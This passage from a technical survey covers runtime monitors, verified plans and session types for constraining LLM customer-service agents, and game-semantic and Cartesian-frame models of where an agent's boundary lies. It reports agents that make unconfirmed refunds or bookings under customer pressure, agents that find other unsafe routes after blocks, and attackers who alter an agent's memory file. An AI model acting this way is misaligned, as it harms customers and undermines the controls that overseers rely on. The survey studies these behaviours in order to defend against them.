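This leaves the shop with two options. It can prove things about the software around the model, as in the worked example, where the model is part of f. Such a proof holds for every language model, but the shop still has to connect the "approve" command to the customer alone. Or it can check each play as it occurs, using a monitor between the model and its tools that examines each call before it runs.

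### Monitors and verified plans

Many research groups published such monitors in 2026. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write each rule as a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. One example assumes that a policy service provides valid authorisation data and guarantees that the agent refunds no more than the authorised amount. If the service fails, the monitor attributes the failure to the environment instead of the agent. Winning strategies on A ⊸ B are conditional in a similar way.

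They tested their monitor, ContrAgent, on SOPBench, which has customer-service tasks in seven domains. Some tasks are allowed under the written procedure and some are not. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the results were:

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent not told the rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
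| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. These are strong results, but SOPBench supplies its rules in a structured form that converts easily into contracts, whereas most shops have only a written manual. ContrAgent also grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work.

A monitor that only blocks actions can leave an agent stuck. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel agent whose customer asks for business class without the urgent reason that company policy requires. AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based monitor, blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in 5 of those the agent never booked any flight. In another task, a language model acting as judge blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups.

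MENTOR tells the agent what it can do instead. It converts the temporal rules into a finite game between the agent and its environment and computes a strategy template, like the ones described earlier for reactive synthesis. At each position, the template marks which calls are unsafe and which make progress on an unfinished duty. A separate solver checks the arguments of each call and can repair them, so MENTOR tells the travel agent to make the same booking in economy.

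Anand and colleagues count a task as reliably solved only if all five attempts succeed. By this measure, MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less, from 55% to 64% and from 23% to 26%. In a comparison with three other guards, across four open-weight models and four domains, MENTOR had the highest single-attempt success in 14 of the 16 combinations and AgentSpec in the other two. MENTOR checks only tool calls, so a shop would have to make "confirm" a tool as well. Its developers say it isn't suitable for tasks that require talking to people.

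*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies a plan before the agent acts. Each tool has a contract that states what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. Other rules link calls, for example by requiring a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. A language model writes a plan as a graph of steps and conditions, and the program verifier Dafny checks every path through it. In one example, Dafny rejects a plan that cancels any booking made within the last 24 hours, because the plan never checks whether the passenger has already flown.

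Unlike the model, the plan is a text with an exact meaning, so compositional reasoning works again. A larger plan can use a verified sub-plan as if it were a tool, relying only on the sub-plan's contract. The model may still depart from the plan, so SOTERIA also has a monitor that checks each call.

He and his colleagues ran four models on 207 tasks and compared SOTERIA with an unguarded agent and three other guards. SOTERIA had no violations, while every baseline had them in at least 7% of its runs. With SOTERIA, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% under the best baseline, and 90.4% of retail tasks, compared with 46.5%. On a set of longer tasks, mostly involving files and documents, it completed only 18.6%, compared with 11.6%. An airline task cost about $0.80 with SOTERIA and $0.32 with no guard.

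The gains in completed tasks are better evidence than the absence of violations, because the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation. He and colleagues also corrected some of these rules while auditing the results. Most of the gain in completed tasks may come from the monitor, at least for some models. For Gemini 3 Flash, plans without verification completed 32% of airline tasks without a violation. Verification left this unchanged, reusable sub-plans raised it to 38%, and the monitor raised it to 62%.

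### What blocking cannot achieve

Like the payment layer, a monitor can enforce limits on what an agent does, but it can't make the agent take a required action. A duty to eventually send a confirmation after each refund is a liveness property, so no unfinished conversation violates it. ContrAgent therefore keeps the duty open, reminds the agent at the end of the session, and records a failure if the duty is still unmet. MENTOR prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is open, but on one benchmark it gives up after 25 tool calls. SOTERIA verifies that every successful path through the plan includes the required follow-up, but the model still has to carry it out.

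A deadline only partly solves this. If the agent must pay within 20 moves of the approval, the monitor can detect exactly when the agent has failed, but there is no call for it to block. To guarantee the payment, the surrounding software would have to pay the customer itself or pass the case to a person.

Blocking can even make the agent less likely to finish the task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a guard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has replicated this result. The gains from MENTOR and SOTERIA suggest that guidance after a block makes a large difference.

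How a monitor responds to a violation also matters. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gave seven models procedures to follow with artificial arithmetic tools and scored how much of each procedure they obeyed. One monitor blocked a bad call with a warning but allowed the call if the agent repeated it. This improved the scores of five models. A stricter monitor, which ended the run after repeated violations, gave four models their worst scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.60 without a monitor, 0.87 with warnings and 0.53 with the strict monitor. Ending a real transaction halfway could also leave the shop's records inconsistent.

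Most monitors also have access to only one conversation at a time. To enforce the rule that English and Spanish speakers get the same offer, a monitor would need a record of the agent's offers in other conversations.

### Session types

Some programming languages can check the order of messages before a program runs, using session types. A session type describes everything that may pass over a channel, in order, and who chooses at each point. From the agent's side, a refund could have this type:

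`?refund . !confirm(sum) . &{ yes: ⊕{ paid, refused }, no: !done }`

Here ? means the agent receives a message and ! means it sends one. The symbol & marks a choice by the customer, so the agent must handle both "yes" and "no", while ⊕ marks a choice by the agent. These two kinds of choice match those in a strategy specification. The customer's side of the channel has the dual type, which swaps ? with ! and & with ⊕, just as the dual of a game swaps Player and Opponent. But a basic session type can't require the agent to pay the sum it confirmed, because it describes the kind of each message and not its exact content.

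Simon Castellan and Nobuko Yoshida made the connection to game semantics precise in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2019). They interpret each session type as a game and each well-typed process, written in a small language for message-passing programs, as a strategy on that game. The main difficulty was that a sender in their original language waits until the receiver takes the message, whereas strategies in most concurrent game models send without waiting. They built a game model with synchronous messages and proved it fully abstract. They also proved that, in the version without waiting, every finite strategy has a process that carries it out.

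This is the closest link between game semantics and the protocols that people now write for agents. A session type for an agent defines a game, but the results about processes apply only to programs that a type checker can read. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) makes this point about language models and proposes enforcing the protocol while the agent runs.

Concordat is a Python library that offers the model only the tools that are legal at the current point in the protocol. In its introductory example, a refund agent, the model can at first only verify the customer's identity. If that succeeds, it can propose a refund, and after that it can only ask a person to approve one. The approach taken so far keeps wrong payments in the game and uses the specification to reject strategies that make them. Concordat instead makes such moves impossible, which is safer if the model has no other way to reach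 the payment service.

Sikaroudi tested a simpler two-state protocol on 50 airline tasks. The agent could change a booking only if the customer's latest message contained a yes. A language model played the customer and answered the agent's first request for confirmation with something like "just do it and stop asking". An ordinary agent with the rule in its prompt made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with GPT-4.1. With Concordat there were none. The number of successful runs changed little, from 112 to 105 with Haiku and from 20 to 22 with GPT-4.1. In the first set of Haiku runs, the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted.

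The study is small and covers one domain, and the ordinary Haiku agent followed the rule whenever customers cooperated. But the study shows that an agent can follow a rule in friendly tests and break it under mild pressure.

Concordat also checks new versions of an agent. A new version passes if, after deleting any steps it adds, each of its runs is also a run of the original. This catches a "fast refund" agent that skips the approval. But the check doesn't require the new version to keep every choice the original offered, so an agent whose approver can no longer say no would apparently pass. Alternating refinement would catch this, because it also requires the new version to accept every input the original accepted. Faella and Legay report that a step-by-step version, called alternating simulation, can be checked in polynomial time on finite systems, so a library like Concordat could probably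 use it.

### Turning events into moves

All these systems need somebody or something to translate what happens in a conversation into formal moves. Concordat counts a customer's message as approval if it contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah", so it would accept "yes, but not that one", as Sikaroudi acknowledges. The study uses the same test to count violations, so Concordat's count of zero violations is true by definition. Sikaroudi read the customer messages behind 49 flagged changes and found two that said "go ahead", which a reasonable person might count as approval.

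*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) reports the error in an easier step, sorting tools by what they do. The software looks for keywords in a tool's name to decide whether the tool makes payments, deletes something or sends data out. Its labels exactly matched those assigned by people for 47 of 54 tools. Of the labels it gave, 90% were correct, and it found 84% of the labels it should have given. An earlier version treated "ack" as a sign of approval and so matched tools with "Slack" in their names.

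Such errors change the monitor's results. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, against rules such as "no payment without an earlier approval". The rules fired on 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. With other ways of sorting the tools, they fired on 69.0% to 79.9% of successful attacks and 26.0% to 43.9% of harmless runs.

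Many of the false alarms occur simply because none of the 6,899 recorded runs contains an approval. The user in AgentDojo sends a single message at the start and has no later turn in which to approve anything, so a rule that requires approval forbids every payment. Any logic that uses the user's moves needs records that contain them, such as those from τ-bench, where customers and agents hold a conversation. There, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain an approval before the agent makes a change.

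When a language model does the translating, the result can depend heavily on which model it is. MENTOR uses one to turn requests and free-text tool results into events. Anand and colleagues varied this model while Qwen3 acted as the agent, and measured how often all three attempts at a task succeeded:

| Model that labels events | Domain with synthetic tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 35% |
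| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 39% |
| Small model trained for labelling | 68% | 44% |
| Five open-weight models without such training | 2% to 7% | 35% to 44% |

In the first domain, the untrained labellers made the agent perform much worse than it did with no monitor. In retail, the choice of labeller hardly mattered. So a shop can't assume that a labeller that worked on someone else's conversations will work on its own.

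Translating the manual into rules introduces errors. In an operations domain, Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 64% of tasks with rules written by Claude Opus 5, but on 34% with rules written by a Claude Sonnet model. In MENTOR, one model writes the rules while another writes sample conversations and labels them as acceptable or not. The two models then resolve their disagreements. Their agreement is some evidence that the rules are right, but both could misread the manual in the same way. He et al. had people check every rule, which took a few hours for each of their three benchmarks.

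Moves can also leave out too much detail. Anand and colleagues found a benchmark whose scorer checks which tools an agent calls but not the arguments. In 68% of the patient-registration runs that the benchmark counted as successful, an unguarded Qwen3 agent registered patients with details that contradicted what it had just looked up. For the refund agent, the equivalent mistake would be to record pay(20) and pay(200) as the same move.

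The shop can avoid much of this by designing the interface so that important events need no interpretation. Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button, for real use. The button could send yes with the identifier of the "confirm" it answers, which would also supply the justification pointer that the payment rule needs. Payment orders already have a fixed format. A language model would still have to interpret complaints in customers' own words, but if the payment layer accepts approvals only from the button, a misread complaint can't release money.

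## Does the line between agent and environment hold?

In game semantics, Player and Opponent affect each other only by making moves. But a real agent runs on a machine that other people can access. An administrator may rewrite the refund agent's instructions while a customer is still deciding, or an attacker may change the file where the agent keeps its notes.

### The objection from embedded agency

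Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two agents. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence, and differs from Alexei in four ways:

- she has no well-defined input and output channels;
- she is smaller than her environment;
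- she can reason about herself and improve herself;
- she consists of the same kind of parts as her environment.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and find dualistic assumptions throughout the best current theories of rational agency. Player is dualistic too, but most of Emmy's features cause few problems for a specification. Being smaller than her world is a problem for theories in which an agent must hold a complete model of it, but a strategy only has to give a reply to each move, so the refund agent can follow one while knowing very little about its customers. If the agent consists of parts that exchange messages, composing the parts' strategies gives their joint strategy.

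An agent that reasons about itself runs into a stranger problem. In one of their examples, an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Before choosing, it searches for proofs about the results of each choice. One statement it might try to prove is "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If this were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the $5. Both halves would then be true, the second because logic counts an if-statement with a false condition as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, a statement is provable if one can prove that a proof of it would make it true. An agent that searches long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

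That is a serious problem for whoever designs the agent's reasoning, but a specification can still require the agent to take the 10. An agent that takes the 5 then violates the specification, whatever its reasoning.

### Changing the agent between moves

An agent may also rewrite its own program. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) notes that in the standard model an agent's actions affect only the environment, and adds actions that change how the agent will choose later. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) splits each action into two parts, one that acts on the world and one that selects the agent's policy for the next step.

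Game semantics needs no such addition if the changes depend only on the play so far. Suppose the refund agent runs one program until its first payment and then replaces that program with another. The agent's replies still depend only on the play so far, so a single strategy describes the agent before and after the change.

The model does fail when somebody else changes the agent's program, because a strategy is a fixed set of plays. Suppose the agent's strategy contains `refund, confirm, amount?, 20, yes, pay(20)`, but an intruder replaces the agent's program just before the `yes`, and the new program pays 200. The resulting play isn't in the strategy, so theorems about the strategy are still true but no longer apply to the machine in the shop.

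The designer can repair the model by making the edit a move. The environment plays edit(p), where p is the new program. The agent replies "noted" and follows p from then on. The strategy now covers the play `refund, confirm, amount?, 20, edit(p), noted, yes, pay(200)`. But no agent can now satisfy the payment rule, because the environment can always install a program that breaks it.

The shop therefore has to restrict the edits. It could accept a new program only if every continuation of the current play under that program obeys the rule. If the original program also obeys it, no sequence of accepted edits can lead to a violation. The shop could check this for the payment layer, whose strategy a computer can work out, but not for a new set of language-model weights.

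An extreme version of the problem appears in a framework by Orseau and Ring, described in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). At every step, the environment may produce a new agent, including its program and hardware. A history is then a list of agents π₁, π₂, ..., and ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁, ..., πₜ) is the probability of the next one. The framework can represent any way of embedding an agent in a world, but a designer who controls only π₁ can guarantee very little, because every later agent depends on ρ. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a more recent theory of embedded agents, does not cover cases where the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy.

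The line between agent and environment can hold even when the agent is part of the environment. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the environment as a universal computer that runs the agent, but still characterises the agent by its inputs and outputs.

### Two boundaries for one agent

In game semantics, the modeller chooses where to draw the line, which partly answers the objection. In Abramsky's example, Tom, Tim and Tony are talking in a room, and each is the system from his own point of view and part of the environment from the others'.

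The refund agent's boundary can move in the same way. Suppose the agent saves each sum it names in a memory file and reads the file before paying. The designer can count the file as part of the environment or as part of the agent:

| Step | Move | Who makes it | Play with the file inside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refund | Customer | refund |
| 2 | confirm | Agent | confirm |
| 3 | amount? | Customer | amount? |
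| 4 | write(20) | Agent | (hidden) |
| 5 | saved | File | (hidden) |
| 6 | 20 | Agent | 20 |
| 7 | yes | Customer | yes |
| 8 | read | Agent | (hidden) |
| 9 | 20 | File | (hidden) |
| 10 | pay(20) | Agent | pay(20) |

The agent can be innocent when the file is part of the environment, but isn't when the file is part of the agent. Depending on where the designer draws the boundary, the same system is either one strategy with a memory or an innocent strategy connected to a memory cell, as in the result that Castellan and Clairambault describe.

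The boundary also determines which component is at fault. Suppose an attacker changes the file so that it returns 200 at step 9, and the agent pays 200. If the file is part of the agent, the agent named 20 and paid 200, so it broke the payment rule. If the file is part of the environment, the agent correctly paid the sum it read, and the file is at fault. *Imperative Programs as Proofs via Game Semantics* (2013) calls a memory cell that doesn't return the last value written to it a "bad variable". Game models of languages with memory include such cells, and the paper constructs a logical formula that rules out this behavior for a cell that a program writes only once. If the shop treats the file as part of the environment, it needs either a similar assumption about the file or an agent that works without one.

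Moving the file outside turned an edit of the agent into an ordinary move by the environment. The designer could do the same with the agent's instructions and then with the model's weights, since people can change those too. But then only the code that runs the weights would be left inside, and a specification of that code would contain nothing about refunds, so the designer has to stop somewhere and protect whatever remains inside.

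Whether a strategy is deterministic also depends on where the boundary is drawn. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites Nan Jiang's example of a learning algorithm whose random-number generator can be placed inside or outside the boundary. If the refund agent's generator is outside, each random draw is an Opponent move, so a language-model agent can satisfy the textbook condition that a strategy is deterministic. The paper argues that whether something counts as an agent depends on choices like this one, but the argument is philosophical, not a formal proof, and it leaves open how to choose a boundary.

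An agent sometimes uses its surroundings as memory even though nobody planned it. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an artifact as an observation that guarantees a different observation came earlier. A folded page, for example, shows that somebody had the book open. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be removed from it without making the next observation harder to predict.

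They also trained agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. A simple learner that could see the shortest path earned more reward with 16 weights per action than one that saw no path earned with 64. The shortest path also shows the agent where to go, so that comparison doesn't isolate memory, but the researchers report a similar effect in an experiment where the path formed during the interaction. A refund agent might likewise recover an old sum from a list of pending payments, so an audit of its memory file alone could miss what it remembers.

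Copies of an agent raise the same question. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if two copies run the same program, an agent may think it controls one or both, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself. If a shop's software restores saved agents, counting all copies as one Player is safer because they share the customer's single approval.

### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant (2020) developed a theory in *Cartesian Frames* that lets one choose the boundary between agent and environment and compare it with alternatives. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) present part of the theory for philosophers under the same title. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible outcomes is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and the function · : A × E → W maps each pair of options (a, e) to an outcome a · e.

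For the refund agent, a small frame looks like this:

| Agent's option | Customer would say yes | Customer would say no |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first and obey the answer | Approved payment | No payment |
| Pay at once | Unapproved payment | Unapproved payment |

The top row contains no unapproved payment, so the agent can guarantee that none occurs. Swapping rows and columns gives the **dual** frame, in which the customer is the agent. Each of the customer's two rows contains an unapproved payment, so the customer can't guarantee the same thing.

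Mathematicians already knew these objects as Chu spaces, which provide models of linear logic, the logic that also underlies the constructions on games. To combine frames, one needs a way to translate between them. A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and f in F.

The function g translates the first agent's options into the second's, h translates the environment's options in the opposite direction, and the outcome must be the same either way. The main operations are:

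| Operation | Agent's options | Environment's options | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual, C* | E | A | The two sides swap places |
| Sum, C ⊕ D | One option from A or B | A pair from E × F | The agent chooses which frame to act in |
| Tensor, C ⊗ D | A pair from A × B | A morphism from C to D* | Two agents act as a team |
| Internal hom, C ⊸ D | A morphism from C to D | A pair from A × F | D with a gap where C's agent fits |

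Each element of the environment of a tensor of C and D is a morphism from C to D*, a pair of functions that map each agent's choices to environments for the other. The two functions must give the same outcome for every pair of choices. In the refund example, let D be the dual of C, so that the team consists of the agent and the customer. D* is then C, so the morphisms are those from C to itself. The only one is the pair of identity functions, because any other pair would change an outcome. The team's frame therefore has four rows and one column, which means the agent and the customer together determine the outcome.

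Linear implication and the tensor have similar roles for games and frames, but duals work better for frames. Every frame has a dual because a frame has no first move. In Abramsky's games Opponent always starts, so swapping the sides would make Player start, which his definition excludes. He notes that requiring Opponent to start restricts his model to a fragment of linear logic.

Frames can also describe precisely what changes when the memory file moves from the agent to the environment. Let X be the agent's options without its file, Y the file's possible behaviours, and Z everyone else's options. A function f from X × Y × Z to W gives the outcomes. The frame is (X × Y, Z, f) when the file is part of the agent and (X, Y × Z, f) when it is part of the environment. Garrabrant and colleagues call the change from the first frame to the second externalizing. They also define committing, which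 deletes some of the agent's options, and assuming, which deletes some of the environment's. For example, the payment rule commits the refund agent to the top row of the table above, and assuming the file is reliable would delete the corrupt behaviours from Y.

A guarantee still holds when part of the environment is moved inside the agent. Suppose an option x leads to a safe outcome for every y in Y and every z in Z. Then the pair (x, y) is safe for every z, whichever file behaviour y the designer chooses. A shop that has proved its agent safe with an untrusted file outside can therefore bring any file inside. A guarantee proved with the file inside may not hold once the file is moved outside, because an agent that is safe with a reliable file may be unsafe with a corrupt one. The frame with the file inside also treats the file's behaviour as a choice that the agent's side can make, which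 is wrong if an attacker controls the file.

### Recovering time

A frame contains no sequence of moves, so it can represent a conversation only if each option is a complete plan, such as a strategy, and each outcome is a complete play. Because customers can ask "amount?" any number of times, the full refund table has infinitely many rows and columns.

*Time in Cartesian Frames* recovers some of the order by comparing frames. In its example, Yosef chooses the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe chooses the second, and Yosef chooses the third. Yosef has eight plans because he picks one of two first digits and one of four rules for choosing the third digit given the second. Zoe has four plans: always choose 0, always choose 1, copy the first digit, or choose its opposite.

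In this theory, an agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its plans, it also has the plan "follow the first if the fact holds and the second if it doesn't". Yosef can't observe Zoe's digit in the original frame, because he would have to choose the first digit based on hers, which she hasn't chosen yet. He can observe it if we treat the first digit as part of the environment. The new frame has four columns, one for each pair of opening digits, and 16 rows, one for each rule for choosing the third digit from that pair.

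Repeating this step gives a sequence of frames that represents time. In each successive frame, the agent controls less and can observe more. For instance, once the refund agent has named 20, it can no longer choose the disclosed sum, but it can later make its payment depend on the customer's answer. The order of moves in the refund game already represents all of this. Garrabrant lists the treatment of time as an open problem and believes the theory has only begun to address it.

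### Agent and environment as dual machines

Another approach keeps time but adds states. scottviteri (2022), in *REPL's*, describes the agent and the environment as two machines that run in step. Let S be the environment's states and A its outputs, and let S′ and A′ be the agent's. Each machine has two functions:

| Machine | Print: what it outputs | Eval: how its state changes |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | S → A | S × A′ → S |
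| Agent | S′ → A′ | S′ × A → S′ |

Swapping the two sides swaps the rows, so each machine is the other's environment. Their interaction forms a tree, as in a game, except that both sides move at once instead of alternating. Mathematicians call such a state-based system a coalgebra, a set of states with a map that gives each state's behaviour.

*Coalgebras, Chu Spaces, and Representations of Physical Systems* (Abramsky, 2009) compares coalgebras with Chu spaces. Unlike Chu spaces, coalgebras can represent what happens after a system answers a question, but ordinary coalgebras don't let translations run in opposite directions on the two sides, as g and h do in Chu spaces. Abramsky proves that, for a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, Chu spaces correspond exactly to "static" coalgebras, in which answering never changes the state. The refund agent isn't static, because the effect of a yes depends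 on whether the agent has named 20 or 200.

A closer connection may be possible. *Interaction Laws of Monads and Comonads* (Katsumata, Rivas and Uustalu, 2019) studies programs that request effects and machines that perform them, and shows that one kind of law for their interaction is a more abstract form of Chu space. But this result concerns programs, and the machines in *REPL's* still depend on a fixed line between agent and environment. Each machine's state changes only through its own Eval function, so the model cannot represent an intruder who overwrites the agent's state directly.

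### When the boundary itself changes

Frames make it possible to compare two boundaries, but each frame has only one. A game also has only one, because its definition assigns each move to Player or Opponent, and no play can change that assignment. Fresh names can add new tools and customers during a conversation, but they don't turn part of the environment into part of the agent.

The boundary between an agent and its environment may need to change while the agent runs. Suppose the refund agent starts a helper agent in the middle of a conversation and gives it access to the payment service. If the helper counts as part of the agent, the payment rule applies to its payments, and the shop has to check the helper too. If it counts as part of the environment, its payments are Opponent moves, and a rule about the agent's own payments doesn't cover them. The shop can write a specification for either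 case in advance, or forbid the agent from handing over the payment tool. But no published account appears to provide a specification that stays valid however the boundary changes during a run.
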